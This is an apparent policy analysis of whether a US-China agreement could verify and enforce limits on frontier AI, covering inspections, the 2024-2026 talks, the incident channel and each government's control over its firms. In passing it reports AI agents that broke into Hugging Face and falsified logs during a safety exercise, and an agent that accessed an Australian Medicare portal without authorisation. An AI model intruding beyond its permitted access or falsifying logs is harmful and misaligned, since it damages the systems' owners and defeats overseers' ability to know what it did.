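Several layers of verification help only if they fail for different reasons. If each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would expose it 88 percent of the time, and the three that rely on people would expose it 66 percent of the time. But a government that kept its staff loyal and silent would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, so the real chance for those three could be well below 66 percent.

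Baker's 2023 study is the most encouraging about what governments will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and nearly every country disclosed its civilian nuclear sites, so governments might also agree to disclose the locations of data centres. He also estimated that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. This assumes that nobody can use ordinary consumer chips to get around the rules, and that someone develops a secure and affordable way to inspect AI hardware.

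| Proposal | What it would check | How ready it is | What it assumes about the parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker, 2023 | Training on thousands of specialised chips | Needs new chip features and secure inspection methods | They accept inspections like those for nuclear treaties |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Where chips are, whether they run large training jobs, and whether model tests are genuine | Physical inspections possible now; most other methods years away | They strongly want an agreement, but some may cheat with a state's full resources |
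| Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Several kinds of agreement, including rules on data centres | Pooling resources possible now; data-centre rules within about five years | They will pay for new equipment, and their armies and spies use AI |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Models, data and code on thousands of chips used for months | Whistleblowing and interviews nearly ready; chip methods not | Some are determined to hide violations |
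| Scher, 2026 | Whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research | Whistleblowing and interviews ready; chip monitoring not | They have agreed to a halt but do not trust each other |

These studies are not fully independent. Scher helped write the one by Harack and colleagues, Baker led two of the five, and Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 studies. All of them assume that governments want an agreement enough to let inspectors in. That assumption is needed for any number of parties, but more parties mean more governments to persuade.

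### What a small group makes easier

Two governments can write rules for the particular things they own. American and Russian negotiators could specify how inspectors would count warheads on each side's missiles, and they simplified the system when their arsenals shrank. The Chemical Weapons Convention has to apply the same rules to a country with hundreds of chemical plants and a country with none, and a single member's vote against an ordinary amendment blocks it. For AI, the United States and China could agree on a list of data centres, choose monitoring equipment that suits the chips in each, and replace it when the chips change.

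A small group also exposes secrets to fewer governments. If each government that inspects a site has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking something important, the chance that at least one leaks is 37 percent with nine inspecting governments.

An agreement with few parties exposes secrets to fewer people, but if the United States and China inspect each other, each reveals its secrets to the government best able to use them. A larger agreement could send inspectors from countries that have no frontier firms, and it could let governments reject individual inspectors, as the IAEA and the OPCW do.

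### Secret sites and small experiments

Access to declared data centres, however extensive, cannot prove that there are no others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a monitoring device that could verify nearly everything a data centre does, but the device cannot provide information about centres where it isn't installed. Two governments could therefore comply at every monitored site while continuing to race in secret elsewhere.

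More parties would probably make secret sites and hidden chips easier to find. The IAEA benefits from intelligence gathered by many countries, and an AI inspectorate could similarly learn of hidden chips from governments that had sold them or tracked their shipment. With only two parties, each has to find the other's secret sites largely by itself, and neither has the right to inspect a third country where the other might have moved its work.

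Research is even harder to find than training. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight of these chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. If all 20 million chips in the earlier example were in groups of eight, there would be 2.5 million groups.

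Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, so researchers eventually need to test them on bigger clusters, which are easier to notice. Inspectors could also review the training code at monitored data centres for new methods. This would keep secret discoveries out of the largest data centres, but would not stop anyone from making them or using them at a hidden site.

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on frontier research, most of which involve monitoring people, organisations or chips. He suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI firms, as the US has done with nuclear inspectors at power plants since 1978, and rewarding whistleblowers. The US securities regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only tens of thousands of people could contribute much to frontier research. Scher guesses that making it illegal would cut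 the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls that figure speculative.

Monitoring researchers would intrude far more on people's lives than counting chips, and Scher warns that governments could use it for political repression. Monitoring would also become less effective as AI systems take over the research. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI can do their work, such a project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

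## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have held bilateral talks on AI since May 2024. Their record is some evidence of whether two parties are enough for a deal. By early December 2026 they had produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a promise to set up an incident channel. None of these is a treaty or limits what either country may build.

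### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls this a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides also had different aims: Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judges the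 results modest.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, published before the talks of autumn 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Both countries probably gave up little by agreeing to it. The understanding has no legal force, and neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check that a person still decides.

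The Geneva channel lapsed when the American presidency changed hands. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

### The two texts of September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, in reply to a question at a daily briefing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue about AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date or agenda for the dialogue.

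Chen reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both lists.

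| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | An agreement to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

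The two passages use different names for the technology, but otherwise match so closely that officials probably drafted them together. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI). China kept calling it AI, and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The different names make no practical difference as long as Washington uses "SI" for all AI. They would matter in an agreement that restricted only the most capable systems, because the parties would have to define which systems those were.

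Neither promise needs inspectors, because each government can see for itself whether the other attends a meeting or answers a message. It cannot easily see whether the other has kept quiet about an incident, but the September texts don't define this as a breach. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

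Besides their agreement on AI, the two governments promised faster work on military crisis communications and continued cooperation through a new Board of Trade. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups it set up could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What would count as an incident

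Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger a notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested notifying whenever an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

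During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. Washington would have had to tell Beijing under Triolo's rule, because Hugging Face is based in the United States, but under Chan's rule, whether it had to would have depended on the damage.

Triolo added that each government would first need its own firms to report incidents, and that the channel would need technical staff. He thought it could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A rival that receives a frank report on an escaped agent learns what the agent could do and which safeguards failed to stop it. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies to a telephone line as well as to inspections, although the side reporting an incident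 chooses what to reveal.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from it. The September agreement is narrow, but it does not provide for regular meetings, since both texts mention only the next one.

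Bessent described a somewhat fuller agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These were American expectations, not agreed text. He still described the alert channel as something the two sides had agreed to set up. Experts expected the November exchange to take place around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session there.

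### New chip rules, then a summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent hardware they were not allowed to buy. The H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few of them.

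China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. One obvious countermeasure was to let the suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later that month. But an economist quoted in the article warned that new controls on rare earths would wreck the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

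The meeting on 19 November went ahead anyway and was friendly. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". On AI, it quotes Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", as does Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry's account says that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence but describes no specific safety mechanism. Washington had not published its own account when the first reports of the meeting appeared.

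### Bessent's account of the military understanding

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". This is the most specific result of the meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's published remark about human control covers all AI, but it doesn't mention armed forces, and Beijing did not present it as something Trump had accepted.

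Bessent also gave three versions. The first covers "any military decisions". In the same answer he said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that a human should be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". Many warships have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. The first version would seem to forbid this, while the other two would allow it.

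"Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He said China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. The United States is also moving this way. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026).

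TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult even with full cooperation, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.

### Joint, moderate or minimum guardrails

Trump went further than Bessent at a press conference on the same day. He said that super intelligence might be "too super", so he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and adds that nobody has announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted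 "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

The phrase "minimum guardrails" has weaker support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) attributes it to an NBC interview with Trump, and its headline presents it as an agreement. But in the article Trump says that he and Xi did not discuss what "minimum" would mean. Even if he used those words, they describe a shared wish for some rules, and the Chinese account does not mention guardrails.

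| Date | What came out of it | Whose words | What the other side could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024, Geneva | A first exchange of views | No agreed commitment | Nothing to check |
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | Very little |
| May 2026, Beijing | A decision to hold a dialogue | China's foreign ministry | Whether talks happen |
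| September 2026, Washington | The dialogue and the incident channel | Separate but nearly matching texts | Whether talks happen and the line works, but not whether reports are complete |
| 10 November 2026, New York | Hopes of exchanging testing methods | Bessent | Nothing to check yet |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Bessent and Trump | Very little |

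### Whether either government wants to slow down

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* quotes this alongside Xi's more cautious remark that AI's development should always be under human control. The claim that China rejects a slowdown therefore comes from Trump. Xi's statements in September and November neither reject nor propose one, though Guo's announcement in May referred to promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance.

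Xi and Trump differ more clearly on global rules. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", a day before he announced joint guardrails with Xi. Trump's two statements are consistent if he objects mainly to rules that other countries would help to write.

The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. According to Infobae's *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami* (2026), published on 3 December, the summit's theme is growth through deregulation, abundant energy and innovation, an unpromising setting for new limits on AI. The two leaders also have tariff cuts to finish and a truce to extend before 10 January. If those negotiations fail, the AI talks could suffer, although the AI talks have already continued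 despite the chip rules.

### How well each position predicted this

Those who think few parties help can point to the speed of the 2026 talks. Four months after China announced a dialogue, the two governments had nearly identical texts, and they needed nobody else's consent. A two-party deal is also the only international AI rule that Trump has shown interest in. But the 2024 talks also had only two parties, and they lapsed, so something other than the number must explain the difference. The attack on Hugging Face came between the May and September summits and may have made an incident channel seem more urgent. Both leaders also wanted calm while they negotiated over trade.

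The argument about rivals fits the content of the agreements better. As it predicts, Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only on things that leave neither of them behind and reveal few secrets. The Trump administration even tightened the chip rules in the week of a summit. According to VOA, Chris McGuire said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship can support.

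However, a much simpler explanation is also possible. If Trump is right that neither government wants limits, both would rather race than hold back together, and under Oye's theory no deal would then be possible, however many parties were involved. Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to fail when they have to decide whether to admit inspectors, and the talks have not reached that point. There have also been no comparable talks among five or ten AI powers, so the record cannot show that two rivals find it harder to agree than a larger group would.

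Nothing Washington and Beijing have agreed so far needs another country's help, so whether two governments are enough has hardly been tested. There are early signs that they may not be. To keep computing power from China, Washington had to write rules for data centres in third countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals. Even with a working channel between Washington and Beijing, neither would be obliged to tell Australia about such a breach.

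## Whether the two governments can bind their own AI firms

The United States and China could agree to limit frontier AI, but the agreement would work only to the extent that each government could make its private firms comply. A cap on training would require an American president to stop Google or Anthropic from using their own money and facilities for training that is now legal.

A deal between two governments would also depend on the compliance of many firms. Suppose each firm independently has a 5 percent chance of breaking the rules in a given year, despite its government's efforts. All five American firms usually counted as frontier companies would then comply in 77 percent of years, all eleven Chinese developers in SuperCLUE's ranking in 57 percent, and all sixteen firms in only 44 percent. If better enforcement cut each firm's chance of a breach to 0.5 percent, all sixteen would comply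 in 92 percent of years. The advantage of having few parties therefore depends on how well each government controls its firms.

### What a president can promise

A US president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all 100 senators voted, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

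Senate approval of a treaty often isn't enough to bind companies, because many oblige only the government until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that makes American chemical companies admit inspectors.

A president can also sign an executive agreement, which does not go to the Senate as a treaty. Both houses of Congress approved some of these, including the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. Others rest on the president's own authority, which makes them quick to make but gives him no new power over private companies. The September texts on the incident channel did not need that power because they place no obligations on companies, but a training cap would. A 1961 law also forbids the government to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without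 a treaty or an act of Congress, and it is unclear whether a cap on commercial training runs would count as such a limit.

U.S. presidents have abandoned both treaties and executive agreements without asking Congress, as with the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal. So although a treaty is much harder to make than an executive agreement, it is not much harder to leave. An act of Congress is more durable because a president cannot repeal it alone.

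Congress has been slow to pass an AI law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats take over both houses in January, but Trump can veto what they pass. To override a veto, they would need about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees interest in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

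### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US government has already used export controls to make a frontier firm withdraw two models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

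The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A model's weights would probably qualify as technology, but someone who types a question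 and reads the answer never sees the weights.

The department could reply that a rival with enough of a model's answers can copy the model by distillation. However, the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. He thinks the department might argue instead that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That argument would justify controlling those answers, but hardly all use of the model.

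The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and cooperate with the government.

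Washington can therefore take a frontier model off the market in an evening, at least if the company obeys a letter it considers mistaken. Stopping a training run would be harder, because a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. A licence requirement for weights could bar foreign researchers from working on the model, and Rozenshtein warns that those researchers might include the people needed to fix it. Barring them would slow the project but might not stop it.

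The episode also gives little reason to think the government would treat all its firms alike. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask whether a president would be as strict with a company he liked.

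Emergency powers may not cover training either. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It exempts "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. The law gives the government little to restrict when a company trains a model in the United States, although government lawyers might argue that the company's foreign investors count as a foreign interest.

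A president could also try to use the Defense Production Act. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, a rule Trump cancelled in 2025. Congress wrote the law to increase production for national defence, so using it to halt production would be odd. The courts might also object, since in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. No federal law now in force clearly lets a president halt a large commercial training run in the United States.

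### Rules that stop at release

The administration's own AI rules mostly cover the release of models, not their training. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, asks firms to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Officials cut this from 90 days in an earlier draft. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying the order authorises no mandatory licensing. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September took on no legal duty either.

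By October the government was exercising more control than the order suggested. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped firms from sharing models with other governments. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that even the test for which models the June order covers is classified. Beijing could hardly rely on an American rule it cannot read. If the framework forbids sharing, it would also prevent joint testing that involves access to the models.

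California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover disclosure and safety plans but don't limit the size of training runs. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is little to a firm that spends billions on chips. No US state can make a treaty with China, but the federal government could use the information these laws produce to keep its own commitments.

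Several proposals before Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, and two others are also relevant.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main power over models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill from a Democrat | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from a Democrat | A licence before release |
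| SAFE AI Act | Draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Blocking release, and limiting how fast capabilities or training inputs grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee in both houses | A halt to all training above 10²⁵ FLOP until a new department is ready |
| Anthropic's draft | Shared privately with Congress | Asking a judge to halt a model's release or use |

The SAFE AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would come closest to granting the powers a training cap requires. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also bar developers from modifying existing models above the threshold during the pause, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The SAFE AI Act is milder, but it would put government evaluators inside the companies and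 could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, frontier models would gain about 21 points on its index in those 18 months. That is more than twice the average gap since January between the best closed and open-weight models.

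Anthropic's draft would be much less useful for keeping a treaty. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A training cap is meant to apply before anyone can show such a risk. The draft would also override some state laws, while the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place.

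### How Beijing controls its firms

China's formal AI rules mostly cover products too. Since August 2023, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a firm can train a powerful model for internal use without registering it.

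China's rules on AI services that imitate a person, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable their users' custom human-like agents, the South China Morning Post reported. They were responding to a published rule, whereas Anthropic had withdrawn its models in response to a secret letter, so China's procedure was more predictable in these two cases.

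Beijing can also influence companies by means other than AI law. In 2025 the authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Many technology companies have a Communist Party committee, and in 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

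Chinese regulators showed this power most clearly in November 2020, when they stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before what would have been the largest share sale in history. Its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators the month before. A government that can do this could probably order Alibaba, which Ma also founded, to stop a training run, without waiting for a new law or worrying much about the courts.

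### Where that control is weak

The Ant case involved one famous company and China's top leaders, but a training cap would need steady enforcement across many firms and data centres. Local governments would do much of that work. Local officials gain from growth, investment and prestige, so they may protect companies that bring them. Anhui province, for example, supports the AI company iFlytek, and poorer Guizhou has attracted large cloud computing centres.

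Local governments in China have undermined national policy before. After the country adopted a plan to reduce air pollution in 2013, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. They complied only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A similar delay could ruin a training cap, since one large training run may take only a hundred days.

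National regulators are under pressure too, because they answer to the same leadership that wants a strong AI industry. This makes it risky for them to hold back a leading firm. They also tend to enforce rules in campaigns that are strict for a while and then relax, so a company could finish a forbidden training run between two campaigns.

Journalists, courts and former employees have less freedom to reveal corporate misconduct in China than in the United States, so outsiders have fewer chances to notice it. They do sometimes find it. In 2023 security researchers found that versions of the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Regulators had not exposed this, and the company's internal controls had not prevented it.

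China's civil nuclear industry shows that a regulator can work reasonably well without being independent. Its regulators belong to Party-led ministries, yet the industry has a good safety record, and IAEA inspectors visit some of its plants. This is encouraging for a treaty that relies on technical checks rather than independent officials. But nuclear plants are few and mostly state-owned, while AI data centres are more numerous and many belong to competing private companies.

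American regulators are also susceptible to pressure. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, over suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on its export blacklist in November 2026. Unlike in China, the press found out, and both parties in Congress demanded explanations.

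### The Medicare portal

Incident reporting is a much smaller demand than a training cap. The new incident channel already depends on such reporting, as Paul Triolo pointed out, since a government cannot pass on what its firms have not told it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the two sides could realistically start by discussing how each sees the risks and what each can do about them at home.

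In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, more than two months after the intrusion.

A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the news forward to 3 September at the latest. It would not have made OpenAI notice sooner, and the time before OpenAI noticed may have been the longer part of the delay. To shorten that time, a law would also have to require firms to monitor their agents. The table shows how far existing and planned rules would have helped in this case, and how far they would help if a Chinese firm's agent did the same thing.

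| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Would it cover such a case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Probably not |
| US critical infrastructure rules, not yet in force | The organisation attacked | 72 hours | No, because the portal is Australian |
| China, since November 2025 | Network operators in China | Usually 1 to 4 hours for serious incidents | Probably not, because the harm was abroad |
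| Australia's proposal | Frontier firms operating in Australia | "Rapidly" | Probably |

California's law mainly covers incidents that injure or kill someone, or in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An intrusion in which an agent looked at health statistics might not qualify. Even if it did, a company that learned of it on 26 August would have had until 10 September to report it. The report would go to California officials, who have no duty to warn a foreign government.

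Creating a reporting duty can take years. Congress passed the law behind the federal reporting rules for critical infrastructure in March 2022, and the rules were still pending in September 2026, according to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). The rules would also put the duty on the victim, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible for an incident.

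China's deadlines are far shorter, so by this measure its government binds its firms more tightly. But the Chinese rules cover damage to networks in China. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign hospital might have nothing to report under them. Many companies also report first to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the provincial government may want to protect them. Neither country yet has a national rule that clearly requires a frontier firm to report what its agents do abroad, although these are the incidents the other government would want to hear about.

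Australia has chosen to regulate the foreign companies itself. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety and Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan, announced on 10 November, to require any frontier firm operating in Australia to notify the government of incidents. A new regulator would enforce the duty with "significant penalties". The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI incident, one of which was to explore protections for those who report incidents and near misses. The announcement did not promise to limit how the government could use the information, so a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to say little. The announcement also gave no starting date and did not define which firms would qualify.

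The United States and China could not easily do the same to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing cannot threaten to take away their customers there. Washington could restrict Chinese firms' American business, but people can run an open-weight model without contacting its developer. Each government would therefore still depend mainly on the other to make its own firms report.

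### Control and visibility

It is partly true that Beijing can bind its firms to a US–China deal and Washington cannot. Beijing could probably stop a training run at a major company tomorrow, while Washington would have to stretch an existing law or pass a new one. But the June order shows that American firms may obey even when the law is doubtful, and the pollution campaign shows that Chinese officials do not always carry out Beijing's orders. Another view is that only Washington's compliance would be visible.

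The second is also partly right. Anthropic announced the June order the day it received it. Bloomberg published the secret letter four days later, and the company Legion Legaltech sued the government the following week. Foreigners might never hear of a similar letter from Beijing to Moonshot, or of an order to cheat.

American openness has limits, though. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion days or weeks before Australia did, and the US government has kept its testing framework secret. Chinese firms publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can test them. Those tests reveal little about the models the firms keep private, but the same is true of American models.

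The two views concern different parts of the same problem. Let q be the chance that a government sincerely intends to keep a deal, as its rival sees it, and p the chance that it can make all its firms comply if it does. If a government that doesn't intend to comply will let its firms cheat, the rival should expect compliance with a probability of

p × q

Suppose China puts the American q at 0.9 and p at 0.6, while the United States puts the Chinese q at 0.6 and p at 0.9. Each then expects the other to comply 54 percent of the time. That is well above the 11 percent required in the mildest version of the stag hunt, but far too low for a government that wants to be 90 percent sure.

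An act of Congress that raised the American p to 0.9 would raise China's confidence to 81 percent. A new Chinese law would do much less for American confidence, because Washington's main doubt in this example is about Beijing's intentions. To reduce that doubt, Beijing would have to let outsiders see what its data centres are doing.

Inspectors who found a forbidden run at a Chinese data centre might still not know whether the company had defied Beijing or followed its instructions. Beijing's response would help show which. The United States would have a reason to keep the deal despite the breach if Beijing shut the run down and punished the company, but could treat the breach as Beijing's own if it protected the company.

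## AI firms as signatories of safety commitments

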